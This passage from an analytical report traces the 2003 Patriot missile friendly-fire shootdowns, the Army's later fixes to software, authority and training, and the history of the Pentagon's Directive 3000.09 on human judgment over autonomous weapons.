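The military investigated fourteen officers and court-martialed only one, the AWACS crew's senior director, who was acquitted. It reprimanded both pilots and later barred them from flying for three years. It also made hundreds of corrections, including adding helicopter flight times to the daily schedule and installing new radios in the Black Hawks. Bisbey warns that adding rules after an accident can start the cycle again, because it gives units more procedures that seem unnecessary on an ordinary day. The new schedule was a better fix because it gave pilots information they had lacked.

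### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning small failures can interact in ways nobody expects. They are also tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. According to *Machine Failing*, Perrow thought good management could not solve this because fast-spreading trouble calls for central control, while unexpected interactions call for decisions by people on the spot, and an organization cannot fully have both.

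In 1979, for example, US missile-warning computers falsely reported a major Soviet attack, and the military began preparing to retaliate. Someone had inserted a training tape just as a circuit briefly failed at a ground station, and the numbering of the training messages happened to continue from the last real one. Under Perrow's theory, faults like these can combine even when standards have not slipped. An observer beforehand would see only minor faults and have little hope of guessing which ones would combine.

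Researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts disagreed. They studied organizations with excellent safety records, such as the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organizations. Their members defer to experience regardless of rank, work hard to learn from failures, and shift authority up or down as the situation requires. If these habits keep an organization safe, one would expect them to weaken before an accident. The researchers also found that experienced operators sometimes keep a system safe by getting around official procedures, the kind of behaviour Snook blamed for the shootdown.

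In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on US nuclear weapons, a case that seemed to favor the optimists because no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion. Sagan found a long record of close calls and concluded that Perrow's theory explained it better. The optimists can still point to the absence of a catastrophe, although luck could explain that too. Snook drew on both theories, calling the shootdown "a normal accident in a highly reliable organization."

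*Machine Failing* argues that both theories begin their analysis too late, after a military has put its software into service. Specialists already knew about Patriot's timing error at Dhahran, so it was hardly an unforeseeable interaction. The article also rejects the view that a better culture in the Army would have prevented the error, because the main problem was the distance between the soldiers who used the software and the contractors who wrote it.

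### Hindsight, selection and useful adaptation

Hindsight makes all these explanations of drift look stronger than they are. If crews skip a check on 1,000 flights and one ends in disaster, investigators will find the skipped check and may call it the cause, although crews also skipped it on the 999 safe flights. As *Rasmussen and practical drift* recounts, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker argued that people may depart from procedures as often before safe outcomes as before accidents. Rasmussen had similarly warned that investigators can always find someone who broke a formal rule by following established practice. The teaching page counters that broken procedures are only part of drift, which also includes changes in how people judge risk and what they prioritize.

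The choice of cases is a more serious weakness. Vaughan, Rasmussen and Snook worked backwards from disasters, while the high-reliability researchers chose organizations because they were safe. Bisbey wrote in 2014 that everything known about practical drift came from studies made after accidents. A stronger test would be to record the working practices of many similar units and then wait to see which have accidents, though this could take decades when accidents are rare.

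The Columbia accident is a partial answer, because Vaughan had published her theory seven years earlier. But Vaughan also helped to investigate the accident, and a second accident at the same agency is little evidence about other organizations. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* tests Rasmussen's theory with a computer simulation that reproduces the movement towards the boundary. This shows that the pressures Rasmussen described would be enough to produce drift, but not that they did so in any real organization.

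It is also hard to tell harmful drift from useful learning as they happen. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel argues that variations in how people work usually lead to "a drift to success", as they learn to handle uncertainty. The safety boundary is hard to locate and can move when technology or circumstances change. The AWACS controllers' habit of not transferring helicopters saved effort and did no obvious harm while flights stayed near the edge of the zone, but it became dangerous when two helicopters flew to Irbil. Someone reviewing the habit a month earlier could have caught the problem by asking what its safety depended on and what would happen if a helicopter flew further.

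## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the repairs that followed

When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, the Army sent Patriot back to war with crews it had taught to trust the system. Within two weeks, Patriot missiles had destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A safeguard that commanders added after the first shootdown contributed to the second. The Army later made some lasting repairs, mostly to the software and the chain of command, but did much less about the crews.

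### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March, the Tornado was returning from Iraq and had just begun its descent to an air base in Kuwait, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at the crew. The crew queried the object electronically and got no answer. The crew fired in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed, and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

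Patriot classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its flight profile fit the programmed criteria and it did not answer the identification signal. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The British board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

Several other protections had failed by then. The Tornado's transponder should have answered the query with an encrypted code, but it had a fault that the crew did not know about. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could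 not see the wider picture of the airspace. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) repeated an early report that the Tornado had missed a zone cleared for friendly aircraft. The British board found that the Tornado had followed the published heights and speeds, but that planners might have chosen a different route if they had considered where the Patriots were.

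The board also thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had about a minute to decide, but the Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system." Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time available at under ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. In ten seconds, the crew could have done little except accept or reject the computer's label, while a minute would have let them watch the object for a while first.

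According to the British account, the crew itself decided to fire, so a rule requiring a person to approve every shot might not have saved the Tornado.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, batteries began putting their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley believes commanders wanted a "second look" before each engagement.

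Two days after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. According to Government Executive, the battery's crew had left the system running automatically while they took cover.

On 2 April, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* attributes such "ghost tracks" to interference between the pulses of Patriot radars that were close together and following the same aircraft. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion headquarters that controlled several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

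The interceptor was a PAC-3, a new type that destroys its target by hitting it and turns on its seeker as it gets close. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker found an F/A-18 instead. The interceptor killed the pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley has never believed the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

The safeguard failed because it put the launchers on standby but did not change the engagement mode. That mode determined whether Patriot needed approval to fire, and commanders had left it in automatic. Standby meant that a person had to act before a missile could launch, but that act was a routine step in getting the launchers ready and did not require anyone to examine a particular target.

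The workaround also changed the effect of a familiar order. With a target already on the screen and the batteries in automatic mode, an order to ready the launchers was effectively an order to fire. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The director seems to have expected the second look to come after the launchers were ready, when it had to come before. Rehearsing the new procedure against a simulated false track would probably have exposed the misunderstanding, but commanders were improvising in the middle of a war.

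An Army board concluded that the director had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight, and recommended a reprimand from a general for not doing so. Hawley considered this hindsight bias and thought the reprimand was unwarranted, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements because it includes the F-16 incident, even though the aircraft fired on the battery. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so. It called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success.

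### What the inquiries found

The Army's centre for lessons learned produced a briefing within a few months. In it, Government Executive reported, the centre attributed part of the problem to training. Since the 1991 war, the Army had taught the officers who control Patriot's fire to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". Earlier exercises had also shown that electronic identification was unreliable.

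The briefing recommended operating Patriot manually and making "every effort" to "avoid autonomous fire units". The second recommendation may have been about communications rather than automation, and the two need different repairs. In Army usage, an autonomous unit is one that has lost contact with headquarters, and the British board used the word in much the same way for the battery that hit the Tornado.

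The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. First, electronic identification had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. Second, air defence systems shared too little information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Third, Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks but not this war, in which Iraq's nine missiles appeared among some 41,000 coalition flights. With about 60 Patriot units watching that traffic, even a very rare mistake was likely to happen eventually. The board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

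The Army's board of inquiry was harsher about the crews' preparation. Its reports are classified, but Hawley quotes from them. The board criticized training that relied on "rote drills" rather than judgment, and a "fascination with and blind faith in technology." It concluded that Patriot was "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through what he called "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." He already had the details of the shootdowns and wanted to know how the Army had reached a point where they were almost inevitable.

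The laboratory's team, which included Hawley, traced the problem to the designers, who had automated functions without planning what the operators would then have to do. Later tests showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers did not fully correct the fault, and the warnings did not reach the people who wrote the training and procedures. The Army then put inexperienced people in key positions and taught them routines. When the war began, crews were likely to accept whatever Patriot recommended.

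Hawley writes that developers and users "edged into" this result by degrees over 25 years, as each upgrade gave the computer more to do and the crew more to supervise. The Army did not change its training, procedures or staffing to match.

An Army official later asked how specialists could have worked on Patriot's human side for 20 years and missed all this. Hawley's team reviewed the old assessments and found that the specialists had kept evaluating controls and displays, often with questionnaires, as though Patriot were still a manual system. Signs of the later problems had begun to appear in test results, but people usually dismissed them as isolated training issues that could be fixed later, and mostly they were not fixed. Patriot's evaluators seem to have put off deciding what to do about the problems, whereas NASA had formally accepted the damage to the shuttle's seals.

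Much of this account depends on Hawley, who had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and had some reason to see the shootdowns as confirmation. But the British board and the Defense Science Board, which had made no such prediction, also criticized the Army for training crews to trust the system too much.

### A person at the console

Hawley complained that people assumed a "warm body" at the console was enough to meet the undefined requirement of "positive human control". By that standard, Patriot met the requirement in both shootdowns, because crews and commanders were at their posts. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado met it by deciding to fire. In the other shootdown, the tactical director arguably met it by giving an order that launched a missile by accident. In Hawley's experience, the requirement had little effect on how developers built air defence systems or how crews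 used them.

It is also unclear how firmly the requirement bound Patriot. The law Hawley cites for it covers defences against strategic missiles, which have a much longer range than the missiles Patriot was built to stop.

Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) sets a stricter standard, under which control is effective only if the crew, and not the machine, ultimately decides whether to shoot. For that, the crew needs enough information to understand the situation and the expertise to interpret it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked the information because it was cut off from the wider air picture. The tactical director either did not know what "ready" would do or did not remember it in time. An inspector could check for both weaknesses before a war by asking whether a battery is connected to the network and whether its crew has ever caught a false track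 in training.

Even a better definition might not be enough, because Hawley came to think it unreasonable in many respects to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If he is right, a strict standard would mostly show how often crews fall short of it, and the Army would have to automate less or accept that some mistakes will get through.

### Repairs to authority and software

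The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, acted first. After the second shootdown, it took over the authority to engage targets, even in self-defence, the rule under which a Patriot crew had shot down the Tornado. Hawley does not explain how the Air Force reconciled this with the principle that rules of engagement cannot remove a commander's right to self-defence.

Nobody learned how much the restriction would have weakened missile defense, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017, which makes this one of the most durable repairs. It probably lasted because the Air Force controls the restriction and has a strong interest in keeping it, since its own pilots are among those at risk when Patriot fires by mistake. But the arrangement depends on good communications, and a battery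 like the one that shot down the Tornado might struggle to get permission in time.

The Army also replaced the standby workaround with a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly before Patriot engages a track. Some units had kept using standby after the war, although Hawley considered it a bad way to prevent automatic engagements. According to Armed Forces Journal, Weapon Safe has the same effect as standby without the drawback.

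Weapon Safe corrects the mistake that killed the F/A-18 pilot by separating readying a launcher from agreeing to shoot. It also puts a person back in the decision to fire. It would have done less to protect the Tornado, because the Patriot crew that shot it down believed an anti-radiation missile was coming at them and would probably have agreed to fire.

A third change was meant to give decision-makers a better view. The Army tried out a fire coordination centre at battalion headquarters, modelled on the room from which a crew fights an Aegis ship. If it worked, the centre's staff would decide when to fire, because the Army no longer thought it workable to leave engagements to "two people inside a van". In 2007 Hawley wrote that the Army still had to show that the centre would improve decisions and be fast enough. By 2017 Hawley was reporting that the Army had added oversight to the chain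 of decisions leading to a shot, and called the Army's acceptance that "the system is not always right" perhaps the most important change.

### Training and tenure

The Army added training scenarios resembling the 2003 shootdowns and taught crews how to question Patriot's classifications. But according to Hawley's 2017 account, most of this material was added to the old courses, which had not become much longer.

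Hawley's team had wanted a bigger change. It worked with the air defence school to build a demonstration course in which experts coached crews through repeated practice on hard cases. The demonstration went well, and units were then able to get the extra training equipment. But the Army did little to adopt the new teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

One reason was bureaucratic. When an operational test reveals a fault in Army equipment, the program manager has to produce a "get well" plan, and the Army's independent evaluator monitors progress. If the test reveals inadequate training instead, the evaluator can only notify the commands responsible for training. As Hawley explains, the evaluator believed it had no authority to demand a plan from those commands, and they did not have to acknowledge the problem. The Army could therefore finish the software repairs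 and leave the training repairs unfinished without anyone breaking a rule.

The Army made the least progress on keeping crews in their jobs longer. Operators need several years of full-time work to become competent, but the Army kept moving them to other jobs. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan caused some of the turnover, but a considerable amount came from the Army's normal personnel practices. In 2011 Hawley called on the Army to change those practices. Six years later, crews still did not stay long enough to become truly proficient.

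### What later tests showed

The first major test of the repairs followed an upgrade called PDB-6, which the Army developed to correct problems from the war. From late 2005 to mid-2006, Hawley's team watched a unit prepare for the test. The unit completed its training events but did not reach the required level of performance. During the test, simulated friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Test planners often rewrote events to work around the crews' weaknesses, which made the results less informative. The Army nevertheless mostly ignored the human problems in its request to release the software.

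DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, also found that Patriot worked with other air defence systems markedly better in that test than it had in 2002, although some issues remained. The improvement partly addressed the isolation that had contributed to the Tornado shootdown.

The next test, in 2009 and 2010, was the first operational test to connect two synchronized Patriot simulation systems and give a battalion a combined picture from two batteries. Earlier tests were therefore poorly suited to reveal problems like those behind the F/A-18 shootdown, which involved interference between radars and a misunderstanding between a battalion and its batteries. DOT&E concluded that Patriot had become too complex for its operators' abilities and training.

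Another test ended in January 2013. DOT&E reported that training had not prepared operators for complex engagements in this test or the two before it. The Army had made the problem worse this time by transferring many experienced operators out of the unit before the test.

In 2014, DOT&E's *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)* reported that there was no money to fix the training and that management had decided to accept the risk. Managers had made this decision knowingly, so the weakness was no longer simply drift. But the risk they accepted was "to the operational test assessment", which is much narrower than the risk to pilots flying near a Patriot battery.

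The recommendation to improve training was still open when DOT&E reported in 2017, and so was a recommendation to test Patriot in flight against an anti-radiation missile. Patriot had misidentified the Tornado as that type of missile in 2003.

A later upgrade, PDB-8, included measures against false tracks and a newer electronic identification system. In its 2018 assessment, DOT&E found PDB-8 at least as effective as the previous version, and the test results supported fielding it. DOT&E also found that long-standing training shortfalls continued and that there were new problems in how people and the system worked together. The details were classified.

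The current position is hard to judge because DOT&E's April 2025 assessment of the radar replacing Patriot's is classified. More operational testing is planned for the 2026 fiscal year. *Army Successfully Demonstrates LTAMDS 360° Engagement Capability at White Sands Missile Range*, a release from the US military's media service, DVIDS, describes a test in which a separate command network worked out the engagement and ordered the intercept. If the Army adopts this arrangement widely, it will need to train crews for another change in their role.

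A friendly-fire incident in March 2026 is not yet good evidence about Patriot, because investigators have not settled what shot the aircraft down. Three American F-15Es were lost over Kuwait during the war with Iran, and all six aircrew ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reported general agreement that a Kuwaiti Patriot had shot them down, while AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relayed reports that a Kuwaiti fighter had fired the missiles. Even if it was a Kuwaiti Patriot, the incident would reveal little about how well the US Army trains its own crews.

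### Whether software procurement mattered more

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding blames the way the military buys software more than he blames crews or military culture. The military usually follows a fixed sequence in which it sets requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and soldiers test it near the end, when problems may be too difficult or expensive to fix. Ding argues that this process left Patriot's crews to cope with faults that contractors and procurement officials should have removed.

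Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in training. Congress's auditors had found that the Army went ahead with production in earlier rounds of development despite major problems identified in tests. Hawley told Ding about an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

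Ding concedes that the false track behind the F/A-18 shootdown was relatively unpredictable, so it fits Perrow's theory of unavoidable accidents better than his own. He also accepts that crews were inexperienced and relied too much on the machine, but doubts that better crews would have made much difference with so little time and information.

The British inquiry casts doubt on that last claim. Its board thought waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, and blamed training and firing doctrine for the rush to shoot. If the crew had a minute, a better-trained crew might have used it. But if Hawley's figure of under ten seconds is right, Ding's argument is much stronger.

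Many of the other causes had little to do with how the Army bought Patriot's software. They included the Tornado's faulty transponder, the codes the battery had not loaded, the communications equipment still in transit and the route planners had chosen. The order that destroyed the F/A-18 came from a workaround that commanders had invented within days. Procurement may explain why they needed it, since the Army did not yet have Weapon Safe, but not why the director misunderstood it.

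The Army upgraded Patriot's software several times after 2003, but crews still struggled, which suggests that better software was not enough. This is an imperfect test, however. Ding could reply that the Army was still buying software in much the same way, and the new problems DOT&E found in 2018 support that reply.

Ding's theory is more convincing on why known faults stayed in Patriot for so long than on why crews were so poorly prepared for them. The Army could have lengthened training and kept operators in their jobs without changing any software, and its testers had been telling it for years to improve the training.

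## Directive 3000.09 from 2012 to 2022

Patriot's crews and developers had worked under a promise of "positive human control" that nobody had defined. In November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, a policy for autonomous weapons of every kind. Its main standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment". For the next ten years many people, including some who built weapons for the Army, wrongly believed that the directive required a human in the loop.

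### Why the Pentagon wrote it

The department brought officers and civilians together in spring 2011 to draft a policy, according to *US killer robot policy*, an article by Mark Gubrud of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which opposes autonomous weapons. Opinion inside the military was divided. At a 2003 meeting, senior Navy and Pentagon lawyers doubted they could ever approve an autonomous weapon, because they assumed a robot could not tell civilians from combatants. But in summer 2012 the Defense Science Board urged the department to use autonomy "more aggressively", according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

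Gubrud concluded that the directive overrode the resistance and signaled to manufacturers that the Pentagon was serious about autonomous weapons. An official who helped draft it was more cautious in *DoD issues new directive on use of autonomous drones*. The official imagined two cars, one carrying an ally and the other an enemy, and said, "We don't want to build a robot for that," because a machine would have no advantage in telling them apart. Both accounts could be right, since a policy can provide a way to approve some weapons while discouraging others.

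The directive's stated purpose is to reduce failures that lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things that the operators did not intend to hit. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for United Nations talks in Geneva, American officials explained that the drafters had considered the department's experience with autonomy. The officials cited studies of Patriot's friendly-fire shootdowns as evidence that failures often result from operator error, which better training and closer adherence to procedure could prevent. That explanation understates the designers' responsibility, since Hawley's team had traced the problem back to them. The directive is more balanced, because it also requires realistic testing and displays that a trained operator can readily understand.

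### What the 2012 text required

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The category includes "human-supervised" weapons (called "operator-supervised" in later versions), whose operators can stop an engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. It may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot. Under these definitions, Patriot is a supervised autonomous weapon in automatic mode and a semi-autonomous weapon in semi-automatic mode.

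The directive also counts "fire and forget" missiles, which find their own way to the target after launch, as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely the missile's seeker will detect only the targets a person chose. Gubrud objected that such a missile is in effect fully autonomous once launched. He also pointed out that the directive does not specify what an operator has to do to "select" a target, so a spoken OK might be enough.

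Designers of every kind of weapon the directive covers must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. Because this requirement concerns design, a weapon can meet it even if a tired crew exercises no judgment. Under other clauses, the services must certify that operators have the training they need to exercise that judgment, and regional commanders must not let anyone use or modify a weapon in a way that needs special approval without getting it. The training clause did not fix Patriot's training shortfalls, which DOT&E was still reporting years later.

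How much approval a weapon needed depended on its intended use.

| Weapon and intended use | Approval |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons, against any target | Ordinary procurement process |
| Supervised autonomous weapons defending a crewed base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attack, without selecting people as targets | Ordinary procurement process |
| Autonomous weapons using non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment | Ordinary procurement process |
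| Anything else | Senior review before development and again before fielding |

The exemption for supervised local defence fits Patriot and Aegis, so the weapons with the best-known accidents did not need senior review. There was a good reason for the exemption, because a person is most likely to be too slow in these cases. Human Rights Watch, which wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons, did not object to lighter rules for defences of this kind. The exemption also kept people close to the weapon. Scharre (2023), the former official who led the directive's drafting, explains in his commentary *NOTEWORTHY* that this gave them physical control, such as the ability to shut the weapon down by hand if it malfunctioned. The bar on selecting people as targets would not have protected the crew of the Tornado, because Scharre counts aircraft as objects.

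Under a separate rule, designers of semi-autonomous weapons on drones and other unmanned platforms must ensure that the weapon does not select and engage new targets by itself if the platform loses contact with its operator. The weapon may still finish attacking a target that the operator had already selected.

The senior review required approval from the under secretaries of defense for policy and for acquisition and from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before development, they checked five things, including the plans for testing and whether the weapon would stop or prompt its operators for instructions if it could not finish an engagement in the time they intended. Before fielding, they checked six more, including whether the displays, procedures and training together had been shown to let people exercise appropriate judgment. This was a much more demanding test than whether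 the design allowed such judgment, and the Army had failed to ask a similar question about Patriot.

In cases of "urgent military operational need", the Deputy Secretary could waive all these requirements except the legal review. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) criticized the directive for not defining this phrase and called the waiver a loophole within a loophole. However, the three reviewers had to request the waiver themselves, so a service could not use it to bypass them.

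### The 2017 change

The 2012 directive was set to expire on 21 November 2022 unless the Department of Defense reissued it, cancelled it or certified it as current within five years. In May 2017, six months before the five-year deadline, the department published an amended version. In its summary, the department described the changes as administrative updates to titles and references. A comparison of the two texts mostly supports this description, but the department also deleted the expiry clause without mentioning it in the summary.

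The deletion probably had little practical effect. A Pentagon spokesman had told Gubrud that the ten-year limit was routine, and Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years anyway. Still, Human Rights Watch had relied on the date when it judged how much protection the directive offered, and a reader who trusted the summary would not have known the clause was gone.

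### The rule that people thought was there

The directive does not contain the phrase "in the loop". Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) found the phrase only once in US defence strategy and policy, in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, where officials promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to the President's decisions on using nuclear weapons. Evidently officials could use the phrase when they intended to make that commitment.

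People began misreading the directive almost at once. Reason's *Pentagon Says Armed Drones Will Always Be Under Human Control* relayed a press account that every lethal drone strike would result from an accountable person's decision. Stop Killer Robots, which was campaigning for a ban, told readers in *New US policy* that a human must always be "in-the-loop". In April 2013, Human Rights Watch found the same "basic requirement" and called the directive in effect a moratorium, although it described the waivers accurately. That June, a British member of parliament told the House of Commons that the United States had committed to a five-year moratorium.

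Others read the text more carefully. Duck of Minerva's *Parsing the DoD's Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2012) doubted the press account because of the word "appropriate". In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Gubrud (2012) took the directive to presume that the United States would develop and use autonomous weapons. The spokesman later confirmed to him that the directive was "not a moratorium on anything".

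A reader could easily misread the directive's strong preference for a human in the loop as a rule. Human Rights Watch explained that its term "human-in-the-loop weapon" meant what the directive called a semi-autonomous weapon. Such weapons could go through the ordinary process, while most lethal autonomous weapons needed approval from three senior officials.

Pentagon officials then made statements that reinforced it. In October 2016 Robert Work, the Deputy Secretary, told the New York Times that in life-and-death decisions "there will always be a man in the loop" (quoted in Perlongo, 2016, *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'*). As Deputy Secretary, Work could waive the senior review. He may have been describing what the Pentagon's leaders intended rather than what the directive required, but few newspaper readers would have noticed the difference. When the Army's ATLAS targeting system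 caused alarm, the department issued a statement. *Killer robots already exist, and they've been here a very long time*, in The Conversation, reported it as a promise that humans would always make the final decision to shoot.

By 2021, people who ran weapons programmes also believed that the policy required a human to authorize engagements. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, by Gregory Allen, quotes Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for counter-drone weapons. Pelini said that existing policy required a human "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement." Allen writes that Pelini "is simply wrong." Pelini thought the policy prohibited a kind of weapon that it expressly exempted from senior review.

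Allen's other military example is weaker. General Mike Murray, who led Army Futures Command, said that he would not accept lethal effects on people without a human in the decision, and that this was "well within our current policies". He may have meant only that policy allowed him to set that limit. The claim that official policy required it came from Breaking Defense, the news site that reported the remark.

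This looks more like a misreading from the start than like drift, because the directive never contained the commitment that people read into it. The misreading may have spread. Journalists and campaigners misread the directive in 2012, and in 2021 so did an officer whose job was to decide what weapons the Army needed. But nobody surveyed such officers in 2012, so it is hard to be sure.

The misreading nevertheless made the policy stricter in practice than on paper, at least in Pelini's office, although nobody with authority had decided that it should be. Such a restraint is fragile because it can end as soon as someone corrects the mistake, without a signed amendment. People who had heard Work's assurance might then feel that the Pentagon had broken its word, while the Pentagon could show that the text had not changed. The mistake was slow to disappear, and Horowitz was still listing the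 supposed ban on fully autonomous weapons as a myth in War on the Rocks in 2025.

### What "appropriate" means

Scharre, who had led the drafting, conceded in C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019) that the directive gives the department a process for thinking about these weapons but does not settle the department's policy on autonomy and human control. ExecutiveGov (2019) quotes Work, by then out of office, as saying that the directive applied only to weapons that existed in 2012, which is hard to reconcile with a review that begins before development.

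The United States gave its fullest official explanation of "appropriate" in the 2018 paper for the United Nations talks. It called the word "a flexible term" and said that no single level of human judgment suits every situation. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within one weapon. The United States said that less human involvement is sometimes better, citing Patriot, Aegis and the rapid-firing ship-defense gun Phalanx, which it said can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a person could. It expected such cases to become more common as engineers improve the technology.

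The paper distinguishes judgment from control. An operator might control every part of a weapon but exercise almost no judgment, by reflexively pressing a button to approve whatever the machine recommends. Automation can also improve judgment by freeing the operator from routine tasks. The paper draws a comparison with an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and hands it back once the danger has passed. The pilot briefly has less control, but the aircraft does what the pilot would have wanted.

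This is a serious argument, and the Patriot crews' rote switch-flipping in semi-automatic mode supports part of it. But it is hard to name an arrangement that would clearly fail the flexible standard. Human Rights Watch asked in 2013 whether one operator supervising a dozen weapons would be enough, and neither the directive nor the 2018 paper answers the question. In *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), the United States listed, as one use of autonomy, engaging specific targets that the operator did not know about when activating the weapon.

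None of this contradicted the 2012 text. Gubrud had already guessed in 2013 that the appropriate level might be a decision to send out a robot and let it choose its targets. The American position at the United Nations was therefore a fairly candid clarification. Drift is hard to detect under a flexible standard because there is no fixed starting point. The human role can shrink with each new weapon while every official truthfully reports that it remains appropriate. An observer would need a written record of what officials had considered appropriate for each weapon and why. The senior review might have produced such a record.

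### A review without cases

A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). This had apparently not changed by 2022. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical* reported that nobody had developed or proposed a system subject to the directive's review, and Allen wrote that no organization in the department had even tried to get through it.

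Allen took this as perhaps the best proof of how rigorous the review was. It could equally mean that the review was irrelevant or that people had forgotten it. Breaking Defense suggested that either no programme had met the criteria or the department had granted waivers.

It is quite plausible that no weapon qualified for senior review. The exemptions covered missile defence, and the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon was broad enough to include most guided weapons. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive also did not apply to early research and experiments, and the most advanced autonomous programmes were still at that stage.

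Waivers seem less likely, because a weapon would have needed one only if it fell under the review, and by the Council on Foreign Relations' account, none did. The three reviewers would also have had to request the waiver. Secrecy makes it impossible to rule waivers out, and by January 2023 the Pentagon was declining to discuss particular weapons.

Developers may also have kept programmes out of the review on purpose. Lawfare reports that some leaders in the department treated the review as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems. A developer could avoid it by leaving target selection to a person. Gubrud warned that such a weapon might need only a trivial modification to work without its operator. Whether such a design counts as evasion depends on what the operator does. If the operator really chooses the target, the directive has worked as its drafters intended, by making the more cautious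 design easier to get approved. If the operator only clicks on whatever the machine suggests, the developer has avoided the review without giving the operator much say in the choice of target.

Scharre's commentary suggests another possible explanation, that nobody was checking whether weapons needed the review. Under the 2012 text, nothing in the procurement process required officials to ask, and programmes that wanted a review were not told which office to approach. Scharre describes this as a missing box on a form. If he is right, the 2019 statement shows only that nobody had decided a weapon needed review, not that officials had found that none did.

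There is no public evidence that any weapon went without a senior review it should have had. But for ten years the department had a demanding test of human judgment and no decisions showing how it would apply that test. The broad exemptions and the wish to avoid a daunting process probably explain most of this record. The department tried to repair the procedure when it reissued the directive in 2023.

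### British promises and meaningful human control

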